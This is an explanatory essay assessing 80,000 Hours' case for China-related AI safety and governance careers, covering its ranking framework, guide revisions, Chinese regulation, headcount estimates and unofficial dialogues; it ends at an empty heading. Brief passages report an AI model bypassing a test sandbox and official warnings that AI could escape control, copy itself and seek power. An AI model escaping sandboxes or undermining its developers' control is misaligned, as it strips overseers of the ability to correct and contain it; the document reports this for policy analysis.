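# 80,000 Hours' case for China-related AI safety and governance careers

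## 80,000 Hours' advice on China careers since 2018

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a British non-profit that researches which careers do the most good and gives free career advice. Since 2018 it has argued that some people should become specialists on China. Since 2022 it has also published a career review, an article assessing one line of work, on jobs in AI safety and AI governance that involve China. AI safety is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended and avoid catastrophic failures. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. 80,000 Hours argues that the United States and China are both developing advanced AI, that managing it safely may require cooperation between them, and that very few people work on making such cooperation possible.

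80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement it helped to start that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Its co-founders include the philosopher William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, who co-wrote its first long article on China. In its half-year update for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported a staff of 50 and described AI as the most pressing issue facing society. Its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly named Open Philanthropy. Most of its outside advisers share its basic outlook, and *Research process and principles* concedes that if this outlook is badly wrong, "it'd likely be hard for us to find out and course correct". This matters for the China advice because many of the people who know most about US-China relations come from outside effective altruism.

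### How 80,000 Hours compares problems and careers

Much of the reasoning behind the China advice rests on a method for comparing problems, which 80,000 Hours sets out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours first published the article, by Robert Wiblin, in 2016 and last updated it in 2019. The aim is to estimate how much good one extra person does by working on a problem. Wiblin splits that quantity into factors which multiply together:

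good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra person)

The first factor is scale, or how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. The second is tractability, which Wiblin calls "solvability", or how much progress extra effort would produce. The third is neglectedness, or how few people and resources the problem already receives. Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving less for later arrivals to do. One recruit adds 1% to the workforce of a field of 100 people, but only 0.01% to that of a field of 10,000.

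Wiblin scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times the value, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. For example, a hypothetical problem would score 24 if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1% (12 points), doubling the effort on it would solve 1% of it (4 points), and 100 people already worked on it full time (8 points). Another 100 people would then cut the risk by 1% of that 0.1%, or 0.001%. Each person's share would be 0.00001%, or one in ten million. 80,000 Hours considers such absolute figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

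Extinction appears in the example because 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, judging scale mainly by what matters most for future generations. In this view, an existential risk is a danger that could end civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects.

80,000 Hours' career review of the China path uses the same ideas informally but gives no such score. Wiblin's cautions apply there too. Narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones, and "China–Western coordination on AI" is a narrow part of AI governance, so some of its apparent neglectedness comes from how it is defined. A problem may also attract few people for a good reason, such as the difficulty of making any progress on it.

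For an individual choosing a job, 80,000 Hours also considers personal fit, which is how well someone's skills, background and circumstances suit the work compared with their other options. It estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, so fit can outweigh many other factors. Career capital is the stock of skills, credentials and contacts that stays useful if the first plan fails. Expected impact is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A 10% chance of solving an entire problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain, and a career can score well even if most people who enter it achieve little.

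80,000 Hours uses informed judgement, not a formula, to turn these ideas into the ratings on its website. In an EA Forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the staff member responsible for the rankings described surveying colleagues and outside advisers, then making the final decision with the previous list as a starting point.

### The 2018 guide

Todd and Brian Tse published their guide in February 2018 as *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. The guide is now titled *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. With it, 80,000 Hours added "China specialists" to its list of priority career paths.

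AI was only part of the reason, as Todd and Tse pointed out that China mattered to almost every problem on the organisation's list. It was the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, the largest consumer of factory-farmed meat, a major nuclear power, and home to nearly a fifth of the people at risk in a pandemic. They ranked China behind the United States and Britain on AI, a ranking that now looks outdated, and counted Britain as a contender only because the AI company DeepMind had its headquarters in London.

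Western knowledge of China had not kept pace. In 2013, about 61,000 students at American colleges were studying Chinese, compared with about 198,000 studying French. Effective altruism organisations wanted advice on China but struggled to find people who understood both the country and how the movement set priorities.

Todd and Tse wanted at least 10 people in the movement to have good knowledge of the area within a few years, and elsewhere in the guide they wrote of up to 10–20. Good knowledge meant at least three years spent studying the relevant topics, living in China, or both. They based the figure of 10 on a need for four people on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else, although these add up to nine. To produce that many specialists, they thought it reasonable for 30 or more people to try the path seriously and for the movement to build a network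 of over 100 within two years. They offered all of this as a rough guess.

Todd and Tse had in mind people with an interest in China and humanities research skills. They thought people with strong quantitative skills would probably do better to work directly on AI or biological risks, perhaps with a China focus. They wanted a small number of well-informed people with good contacts, and advised against trying to spread effective altruism in China.

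80,000 Hours rated the path "Recommended" and described the guide as a "medium-depth investigation". In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Todd recalled that the work behind it included a year of research, a retreat in Hong Kong and almost a year of living in China. For the list of careers, 80,000 Hours commissioned several weeks of research from an expert who had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Hong Kong. The guide calls that part "very preliminary".

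Later articles partly replaced the guide. In 2023, 80,000 Hours published general advice on gaining experience with an emerging power, "especially China", and lightly updated the guide that December. The guide still opens with an AI plan that China announced "last summer", meaning 2017, although it uses a 2025 name, Coefficient Giving, for its main funder.

### The career review and its 2026 revision

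80,000 Hours published a separate review of AI careers, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, in February 2022. It covers jobs ranging from safety research at Chinese companies to policy analysis and translation in the West. Perrin Walker read the review aloud for the organisation's podcast *80k After Hours* in February 2023.

The narrower subject of China-related AI safety and governance received a more guarded rating, "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", based on a "shallow investigation". This differs less from the guide's "Recommended" than the labels suggest, because both ratings depend on fit. A recommended path may be the best option for someone "well suited" to it, while a sometimes-recommended path will be the best option for some people whose fit is "especially good". 80,000 Hours does not explain in either article why the ratings differ. One plausible reason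 is that the guide covers several global problems and gives readers more ways to change course, whereas many of the AI jobs depend on a particular combination of language, contacts and nationality. Despite the lower rating, 80,000 Hours still lists the path among nine AI-focused careers in its website menu.

According to its own archive, 80,000 Hours updated the review in February 2026. The revised version has a shorter title, *China-related AI safety and governance*, but copies of the original were still available that April. The quickest way to tell the versions apart is to check the list of Chinese companies, which includes DeepSeek only in the revised version.

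| | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of Chinese interest in AI safety | Job advertisements, research centres, statements of principle, a 2020 survey | Published safety research, regulation, a government risk framework, international dialogue |
| Chinese companies to consider | Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, RealAI | The same four, plus DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, SenseTime and Z.ai |
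| Arrangement of jobs | Three groups, according to how much citizenship matters | One list, with a separate section on citizenship |
| People working on China–Western coordination on AI | About 100, as of 2021 | The same |
| Combined US and Chinese share of world GDP | Over 40%, from 2019 figures | The same |
| Rating and depth | "Sometimes recommended", "shallow investigation" | The same |

The revised text uses better evidence on China than the original, which relied on a survey of 49 AI researchers in China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, conducted the survey in early 2020. About 35 respondents (71%) thought the general level of concern about AI safety in China was moderate, and three (6%) thought it significant, but they were giving their impression of what others believed. In the revised text, 80,000 Hours instead cites actions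 by Chinese institutions, such as the rules for generative AI that came into force in 2023. Its conclusion hardly changed, however. In both versions, 80,000 Hours says the evidence suggests that the problem is "somewhat tractable" but remains highly uncertain how far anyone can increase coordination. It does not explain why much stronger evidence made so little difference. Political tension between the two countries, which gets more attention in the revised text, may have offset some of the effect of the new evidence.

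The list of companies needed the revision most. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not exist when the original text came out. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, and Qwen is Alibaba's family of AI models.

80,000 Hours added a sharper warning along with the new names. The original text presented safety research at a Chinese company mostly as a way to encourage safer development from within, and discussed possible harm in a general section on the whole path. In the revised text, 80,000 Hours warns that working at these companies in particular carries "a substantial risk of harm", because an employee might simply speed up the technology and intensify the race. It also notes that several of the companies face American trade restrictions, which could limit a former employee's options in the United States.

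By contrast, 80,000 Hours' advice became more encouraging about Chinese universities. It originally warned people unwilling to leave China that they might struggle to find a suitable professor or mentor in AI safety. In the revision, it removed that warning and added groups such as Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab, which works on making AI systems act in line with human intentions.

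The revision left other passages unchanged. It still names Google Brain and Facebook AI Research among the leading Western labs, although Google merged Brain into DeepMind in 2023 and Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. These outdated names are harmless, and the 2019 GDP figures mostly are too. The old headcount is a bigger problem because the argument from neglectedness depends on it. Under the framework, if the number of people in the field had grown tenfold since 2021, one more person would add a tenth as much, other things being equal. Readers can treat the review's account of Chinese institutions as current to early 2026, but its estimate of how few people do this work dates from late 2021.

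The review's headcount of about 100 also does not show whether the movement met the 2018 goals. It is an estimate of everyone in the world working full time on China–Western coordination on AI, whatever their affiliation, while Todd and Tse wanted a network of over 100 people connected with effective altruism and interested in any of several problems. About those goals, 80,000 Hours wrote in the review only that it had seen more people exploring the area since the guide appeared.

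The guide and the revised review also disagree about whether any Chinese organisation explicitly works on long-term AI safety. The guide is out of date on this point. It still says that none does, and links to the review for more detail, but the review mentions Chinese laboratories that publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work), as well as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

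## Five reasons to work on China and AI safety

80,000 Hours gives the same five reasons in the original and revised texts, and they follow its framework for comparing problems fairly closely. Cooperation on AI matters a great deal and will not happen by itself (scale). Chinese institutions are taking an interest in safety (tractability), and few people work on the problem (neglectedness). The last reason is that knowledge of China is useful for other things too (career capital).

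### Safety as a global public good

80,000 Hours argues that a lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good, meaning it benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. A country that slowed its own AI industry would make the whole world safer but bear the burden alone, so each country does less than would be best for all of them.

Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs a country $40 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, with a quarter of that benefit going to the United States and a quarter to China. If only one of them acts, it pays $40 billion and gets back $25 billion, a loss of $15 billion. If both act, each pays $40 billion and gets back $50 billion, a gain of $10 billion. But each would gain more, $25 billion, by leaving the work to the other, so neither acts and both miss out on the $10 billion.

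Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Sihao Huang, a technology policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, made the same comparison in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined a weapon that responds in a fraction of a second but sometimes kills the wrong people. If one side deploys it, the other may feel forced to follow, although both would prefer a world without it.

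Racing makes the dilemma worse because a cautious country may also lose its lead. 80,000 Hours qualifies this in its footnotes. A company that arrives second can profit from the leader's research. Drug companies compete to be first without always neglecting safety, because regulators, courts and customers can punish them, but no comparable authority oversees two rival governments.

The dilemma also depends on what leaders believe. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the citizens of the country that caused it, so a government that took the danger seriously would have selfish reasons to be careful. It might then prefer caution as long as its rival was cautious too, and race only out of fear that the rival was racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Reliable information about the other side can be enough to solve it, and many of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends provide that information.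 A prisoner's dilemma needs something stronger, such as inspections, or bargains that trade a concession on AI for one on another issue.

80,000 Hours cites the protection of the ozone layer as evidence that countries can provide global public goods. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying it, and every UN member eventually joined. But that problem was easier in several ways. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at moderate cost. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay. Scientists could also measure the damage over Antarctica. Advanced AI also has few leading developers, but nobody has a substitute that offers the same economic and military advantages without the risk, and experts still disagree about how large the risk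 is. The ozone case therefore shows that global cooperation is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is for AI. 80,000 Hours partly concedes this when it writes that AI may require "unprecedented" coordination.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is more common, but it also has problems. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of nuclear analogies"), warn that AI differs from nuclear technology in its technical nature and its effects on the world. They add that treating the United States and China as a new version of the Cold War rivals leaves out every other country.

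Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) raises the possibility that rapid progress on governance will become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, much of the work before then is preparation, and its value depends on a crisis whose timing nobody controls.

### Why cooperation is unlikely to happen by itself

80,000 Hours offers two theories as reasons to expect relations to stay tense. One is power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in the 1950s. In this theory, the strongest country shapes the international order to suit itself, and war is most likely when a challenger has nearly caught up and is dissatisfied with that order. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, which supporters of the theory explain by saying that Americans were broadly content with the British-led order.

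80,000 Hours itself reports "significant debate" about whether the theory is robust and whether it fits China and the United States today. There are few historical cases to test it on, dissatisfaction is hard to measure, and nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far more destructive. Even if the theory is right, it is an awkward argument for a career, because the more that shifts in power drive the conflict, the less a few extra specialists can do about it.

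The other ground is ideology. Leaders in the two countries disagree about how to govern and which uses of technology are legitimate, though scholars dispute how much of the tension this explains. Ideology may matter less for safety than for other AI issues. Huang pointed out that disasters such as Chernobyl and COVID-19 threaten the legitimacy of authoritarian governments, which gives the Communist Party its own reasons to keep AI under control. He expected constructive talks with China to be much harder on AI ethics than on safety.

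This is encouraging, but it slightly weakens the case. If each government would regulate dangerous AI out of self-interest, AI would become somewhat safer without coordination. Coordination would still be needed for the problems self-interest doesn't solve, above all the fear of falling behind.

People who want to avoid a race also disagree about how to do it. Huang favoured using American export controls on advanced chips to keep a lead large enough for the United States to be careful, while also talking to China. But Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), lists export controls among the reasons that trust between major powers keeps falling. A policy meant to allow time for safety may therefore make cooperation harder. Even so, the two heads of state agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xiao,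 Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States").

### Growing Chinese interest in safety

80,000 Hours originally based its claim that Chinese interest in AI safety is growing on a 2020 survey of 49 researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It reported that 71% of them saw moderate concern about AI safety in China and 96% wanted international conventions to keep the next generation of AI safe.

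The survey is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. CSET's *China AI Brain Research* reports that only 5.8% of the nearly 850 researchers contacted completed the questionnaire. The survey ran from early January to early March 2020, during the COVID-19 outbreak, and the reminders went out over the Spring Festival break. About half of the respondents specialized in brain-inspired AI, a narrow field, and 86% of all respondents had studied or worked abroad, which may have made them unusually friendly to international agreements.

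80,000 Hours also left out the least encouraging answer, which was that there was no concern in China about AI safety. A third of the specialists and 12% of the other researchers gave this answer, 11 of 49 people in total, while three people saw significant concern.

A larger survey, *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?*, supports this. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University, reusing questions from Western polls so that they could compare the answers. The students were broadly less worried than people in the United States and Europe.

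The better evidence for 80,000 Hours' claim comes from scientists and officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a significant shift over two years in how people in Chinese AI discussed safety. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects warnings that are mostly in Chinese, many of them from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. This is a good reason to doubt foreign observers' occasional suspicion that such talk is for show. More recently, the AI scientist Zeng Yi argued in People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, that making superintelligence safe for everyone would require global cooperation, and said it would be better to slow down a little than to rush.

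#### Rules and official frameworks

The revised text relies mainly on government action, starting with the generative AI rules of 2023. Huang objected that these rules cover publicly deployed models and do not apply to a developer training a model in its own laboratory. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) largely support his objection. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 7 does regulate the training data of companies that serve the public, but its requirements cover lawful sources, intellectual property, personal information and data quality. Much of the rest deals with content, including a duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values".

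This gap matters because a model can escape control before its release. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2023 rules would not apply if the same thing happened in a Chinese company's internal test before the company launched a service. Huang still thought the rules were useful because they gave regulators tools and staff they could later apply to safety.

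Chinese regulators have since addressed loss of control more directly. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a September 2024 framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version, which 80,000 Hours cites, added a principle of "preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, the internet regulator issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They call on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and advise that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

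These documents are much stronger evidence than the survey. They show that officials take the scenario seriously enough to plan for it, though the frameworks are guidance and not law.

#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

80,000 Hours also cites a national association for AI safety, which it says leading institutions established in 2024. The date is probably wrong. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, put the launch in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives the same date and notes that a website with the same Chinese name already existed in September 2024, which may explain the error. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives June 2025, which cannot be right, because DigiChina had described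 the association in February 2025.

Singer and colleagues found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American safety institutes, it did not appear set up to test models itself, although some of its member institutions do. They thought the government backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions, while its leading experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophe. For someone hoping to improve coordination, a body set up for international dialogue is useful even if its backers have mixed motives, but its existence is weaker evidence that Chinese companies will build safer systems.

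#### The *Qiushi* essay

The most striking official statement is Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published on 16 November 2026, after 80,000 Hours revised its review. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, possibly threatening human survival. *Qiushi*'s online digest *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") repeated the warning 11 days later.

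The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, which gives more space to inequality between rich and poor countries and to criticism of unnamed states that restrict technology exports. Qing Yuan recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and says cooperation on joint risk assessment and limits on military AI is stuck. The essay is good evidence that extinction risk has become a respectable subject in the Party, but it isn't a sign that Beijing is ready to negotiate about it.

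#### Distrust of risk management

Beijing may also see risk management itself as dangerous. Chinese leaders have feared that measures to control a military crisis would make it safer for Washington to provoke one. If they think this way about AI, they could see an American offer to reduce risk as an attempt to gain freedom of action.

The argument applies well to military AI but less well to loss of control. A hotline or a limit on autonomous weapons might make a confrontation less frightening, but a safeguard that stops an AI system from escaping does not make it safer for the United States to confront China over Taiwan.

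On civilian AI, Chinese suspicion tends to take another form. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in 2026, the state-run newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Huang, citing the China researcher Matt Sheehan, said that Chinese newspapers in the 1980s and 1990s described climate change as a Western excuse for holding back poorer countries. The official position changed after smog covered Beijing, green technology became a business opportunity and Xi took up the issue. A similar change on AI is plausible, but the change on climate took about two decades, and foreign persuasion played little part in Huang's account of it.

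### How few people do this work

80,000 Hours' estimate of the field starts with a guess that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full time on AI governance. It then guesses that fewer than 10% of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West:

fewer than 1,000 × less than 10% = fewer than 100

In the very next paragraph of the review, "less than 100" becomes "around 100", so an upper limit has turned into an estimate.

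The only data behind the percentage come from October 2021, when 80,000 Hours counted staff at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI. Three of the 60 people (5%) worked on China-related topics. At that rate, 1,000 people would include about 50 working on such topics, half the published figure.

Even if the 60 people had been chosen at random from the whole field, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people. They were not chosen at random, and because both organisations are Western, the sample leaves out people in China who work on the same problem. That could make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because 80,000 Hours included affiliates and research fellows, some of whom may have been part-time, and working on a China-related topic does not necessarily improve coordination.

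The field has grown since then. DigiChina lists eight institutions in the new Chinese association, as well as separate AI safety bodies that opened in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the association held a closed-door discussion on testing and standards for advanced AI. Most people at these institutions have other duties, however, so the number of organisations does not show how many people work on AI safety.

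If the field grew tenfold, the problem would lose two points on 80,000 Hours' scale. That is a serious loss, but the path could still be attractive if progress had also become easier. Official interest might make it easier, because governments that are willing to talk need people who can prepare the talks. Official interest might also fill the field with diplomats and civil servants, whom 80,000 Hours does not include in its count.

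### The value of China expertise if the plan fails

80,000 Hours' final reason is that China matters to nearly every problem on its list, so someone who trains for AI coordination and finds no way to help could move to another problem. 80,000 Hours also says that demand for China expertise is growing in the West, but gives no figures.

Political tension probably increases demand for people who understand China, but it also makes that expertise harder to acquire and use. In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. In early 2025 the American law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp rise in investigations of researchers with ties to China. 80,000 Hours mentions this alongside the problem of security clearances.

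The insurance also has a flaw that 80,000 Hours does not discuss. If relations between the two countries collapsed, cooperation on AI would suffer, and cooperation on pandemics and nuclear weapons might too, so the backup plans could fail at the same time as the original one.

Work on competition with China would survive such a collapse and might even expand. Huang studied industrial policy in Beijing before joining RAND, where he worked on semiconductors, a central part of that competition. He regards export controls as good for safety, so he sees competing with China and improving safety as compatible. Someone who entered the field to build trust might find the same job a poor substitute for that work. 80,000 Hours also notes that national security think tanks may face pressure to help policymakers gain a strategic advantage.

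The safest alternatives may be public health and climate, which Qing Yuan recommends as starting points. Both overlap with problems on 80,000 Hours' list, and a specialist who could work on either would depend less on the two governments reaching an agreement about AI.

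## Chinese language skills, research, translation and unofficial dialogue

Most of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends outside China produce either knowledge or contacts. They reduce risk only indirectly, by changing what one side believes about the other. For example, an analyst who reads Chinese can tell policymakers that a feared programme is smaller or larger than it looks.

### What English-speaking readers miss

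Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that Chinese readers quickly get translations of what Western outlets publish on AI, while English speakers see far less of what appears in Chinese. 80,000 Hours cites this point in its revised review. Andrew Ng, former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, had noticed the same imbalance years earlier, according to TechNode's *China tech talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). Many Chinese engineers read English, but few Western engineers read Chinese. Ding tries to narrow the gap through his newsletter, ChinAI, which publishes a weekly translation, usually of an article by a Chinese scholar or blogger.

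In Wiblin and Harris's 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020), Ding disputed four common beliefs about the AI plan that China's government issued in July 2017. He gave these beliefs as examples of what the gap leads to.

One misconception was that the plan started China's push into AI. Companies and local governments already had their own plans, and Ding thought the central government was partly following them. Western observers saw the plan as evidence that they had to catch up with China's planning, while Chinese strategists thought China was behind because the Obama administration had published three papers on AI in 2016.

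He also argued that Chinese ministries, companies and local governments pursue their own, sometimes conflicting, interests rather than acting as a single body on orders from the top. Lenovo, a Chinese company, once voted with the American chip company Qualcomm on a 5G standard, and after an outcry in China it had to deny having voted against Huawei. Similarly, Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that at least four Chinese bodies had a claim to AI policy, and that officials in several of them told visitors theirs was in charge.

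The third belief was that China had overtaken the United States. Ding had built an index that put China's AI capabilities at about half of America's, but by the time of the episode he no longer thought it was a good measure. For example, it measured a country's data by its number of mobile phone users, which is a poor guide to who will build better self-driving cars. Such estimates also go out of date quickly. Helen Toner, then interim head of the Georgetown think tank CSET, told 80,000 Hours in an episode released in November 2025 that Chinese models were probably six to 12 months behind. Two years earlier, she had co-written an article that put the gap at two to three years.

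The last belief Ding disputed, that nobody in China discussed AI safety or ethics, looks even weaker now than it did in 2020. His evidence then was modest, such as a book from Tencent's research institute that called for more awareness of safety. Chinese officials have since addressed loss of control over AI in national guidance.

### Two ambiguous terms

Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", which can cause misunderstandings. Huang pointed out that the government has long used the word for domestic and political security, and that researchers worried about dangerous AI now use it too. A Chinese official who promises to strengthen "AI *anquan*" might mean stopping a model from escaping human control, protecting it from hackers, or making sure it doesn't criticise the Communist Party. The ambiguity has helped safety researchers, because it lets them raise their concerns under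 a heading the government already cares about. But it can also lead foreigners to overestimate how much the two sides agree.

The other case concerns whether China is racing at all. Toner explained that *tongyong rengong zhineng* covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and "general-purpose AI", which in English can mean something as ordinary as a chatbot with many uses. An American who reads that Beijing wants to develop AGI may picture a race to superintelligence when the original called for more useful software. Readers can also make the reverse mistake, since Chinese authors sometimes write "AGI" in English letters or discuss superintelligence directly.

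Two of CSET's senior China researchers argued that China was pursuing both AGI and practical applications. Toner agreed, but doubted that China's leaders were as committed to AGI as the leading American companies were, or as DeepSeek was. This disagreement is about intentions, so more accurate translation would not resolve it.

### Learning Chinese in an age of machine translation

In the 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that an English speaker can reach conversational Chinese in 6 to 18 months of full-time study, roughly four times as long as for most European languages. Learning the formal written Chinese used in business takes at least several years. By the guide's figures, a university course costs $300–500 a month and living in Beijing or Shanghai costs about $1,200 a month, so a year of study comes to around $18,000–20,000 plus a year's lost salary. Benjamin Todd says he learned two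 to three times faster than usual by living in China, trying to speak only Chinese and concentrating on one-on-one conversation.

Todd and Tse thought learning conversational Chinese was probably worth the time despite improving translation apps, but they were much less sure about formal writing. Machine translation has since strengthened that distinction, because it works best on documents. Speaking Chinese helps a lot with making friends in Beijing or hearing what a scientist thinks after the official session.

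Ding was already "a little bit agnostic" about learning Mandarin in 2020. He began every translation by pasting the text into Google Translate, then corrected it line by line and looked up the idioms. He thought someone with no Chinese could read the best English-language work, decide which documents mattered and have a machine translate them. But he also said that a slight majority of his own reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin, and compared relying on foreign correspondents to following Silicon Valley through *Der Spiegel*. He returned to the subject in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025), where he discussed automated translation as a way to close the knowledge gap. His newsletter has also run a professional translator's essay on the same worry, under the title ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*

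Readable English translations are now easy to produce, so the scarce skill is knowing which of thousands of documents to read and how much weight to give each one. A professor's draft law and a State Council notice can look equally official in translation. Translation also hides the ambiguous terms, because a translator, human or machine, usually has to choose "safety" or "security", and the English reader never sees that there was a choice. A good AI system can explain the ambiguity, but the reader has to know to ask about it.

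### Research and translation jobs

In the 2020 episode, Robert Wiblin called it a failing that 80,000 Hours had not given would-be China specialists more concrete suggestions. The career review partly makes up for this by describing five main kinds of work outside Chinese institutions, and it discusses most of the obstacles openly.

| Job | Typical work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| China analyst at a think tank | Reports and briefings on Chinese AI for American or British policymakers | A few American posts require a security clearance |
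| Researcher at a group with a long-term focus | Studying what shapes Chinese AI development, or proposing ways to reduce racing | These groups may have no full-time China post |
| Cooperation researcher | Studying how people and AI systems can reach and keep agreements | The connection to China is indirect |
| Translator or publishing adviser | Translating Chinese AI documents, or advising on Chinese editions of books about AI safety | Full-time jobs are hard to find |
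| China adviser at a Western AI company | Starting joint research with Chinese laboratories, or predicting how an announcement will look in China | Companies rarely advertise such jobs and may fear political criticism |

Think tanks have the clearest record of influence. CSET combines data analysts with its own translators, and in one project they examined almost 3,000 Chinese military tenders related to AI. They found that, alongside the large state-owned firms, the suppliers included smaller companies and universities without traditional links to defence, which is hard to learn from English-language news.

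In 2019 CSET researchers identified the machines that make advanced chips as something China could not easily replace, and the United States later restricted their sale. This is CSET's best-known influence on policy, but it is not the kind that 80,000 Hours emphasises. Toner doubts that the controls on these machines did much harm to relations, because Chinese leaders had expected such treatment since at least 2015, but she was less sure about the controls on chips themselves. For people who would rather study cooperation than competition, 80,000 Hours suggests groups with a longer-term focus, though these groups' work may be further from actual decisions.

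A person could do cooperation research well without any knowledge of China, which sets it apart from the other work in this section. Its founding article, "Open problems in cooperative AI", by DeepMind researchers and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, discusses how to build AI agents that can cooperate and how machine learning might help people cooperate. The methods include mechanism design, which is writing rules so that self-interested parties do best by behaving well. Designing an inspection scheme for two rival governments is one example. 80,000 Hours admits that it hasn't looked closely at related research in China.

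Translation now looks like the weakest of the five as a full-time career. 80,000 Hours' revised section on translators advises readers to consider contract work but does not mention machine translation. The skill is more valuable combined with another job, as it is for Ding, who also does academic research. He thinks others could copy his newsletter in different fields, such as Chinese research on international relations. A small audience can be enough. He once tried a podcast meant for about 50 government officials seriously interested in AI policy.

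### How unofficial dialogue could help

Think tank staff also take part in track-two dialogues, meetings between people from two countries who do not currently work for their governments. Official talks are track one, and track 1.5 mixes officials with outsiders. Huang was helping to run a US-China track-two dialogue on AI when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, though he couldn't say much about it. He described three ways such meetings can be useful.

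Unofficial dialogues can build a community of experts who understand the risks in similar terms. Huang thought this mattered especially in China, where the government had little capacity to study the details of AI regulation and so relied on scholars. Some of those scholars were reading American and British policy documents and meeting their authors.

Participants in some meetings work on a narrow problem, such as military AI, and include retired officials who still know people in government. If they agree on enough detail, the discussion can move to track 1.5 and then into policy. Huang's example was the Brookings Institution, an American think tank that had run a dialogue with China for four or five years and, he said, made real progress on defining military AI systems. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.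 Such groups hope for results like this, but the two presidents had many other reasons to agree, and it is hard to say what the unofficial meetings added.

The last benefit is that people who have met before know whom to call in a crisis and may already have discussed what each side would find unacceptable.

Huang's other example was a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. He said it produced "a commitment, or at least a will" to spend a third of a company's research budget on AI safety. "Will" is more accurate, because the participants, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called on companies to spend that much but had no power to commit anyone's budget.

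According to 80,000 Hours, participants at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, in the same series, agreed that some existing AI systems have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' control. The participants included leading Chinese scientists. This is good evidence that experts from both countries can describe the problem in the same way. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think, because people who attend a meeting on AI safety are likely to be worried already.

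### China's draft AI law

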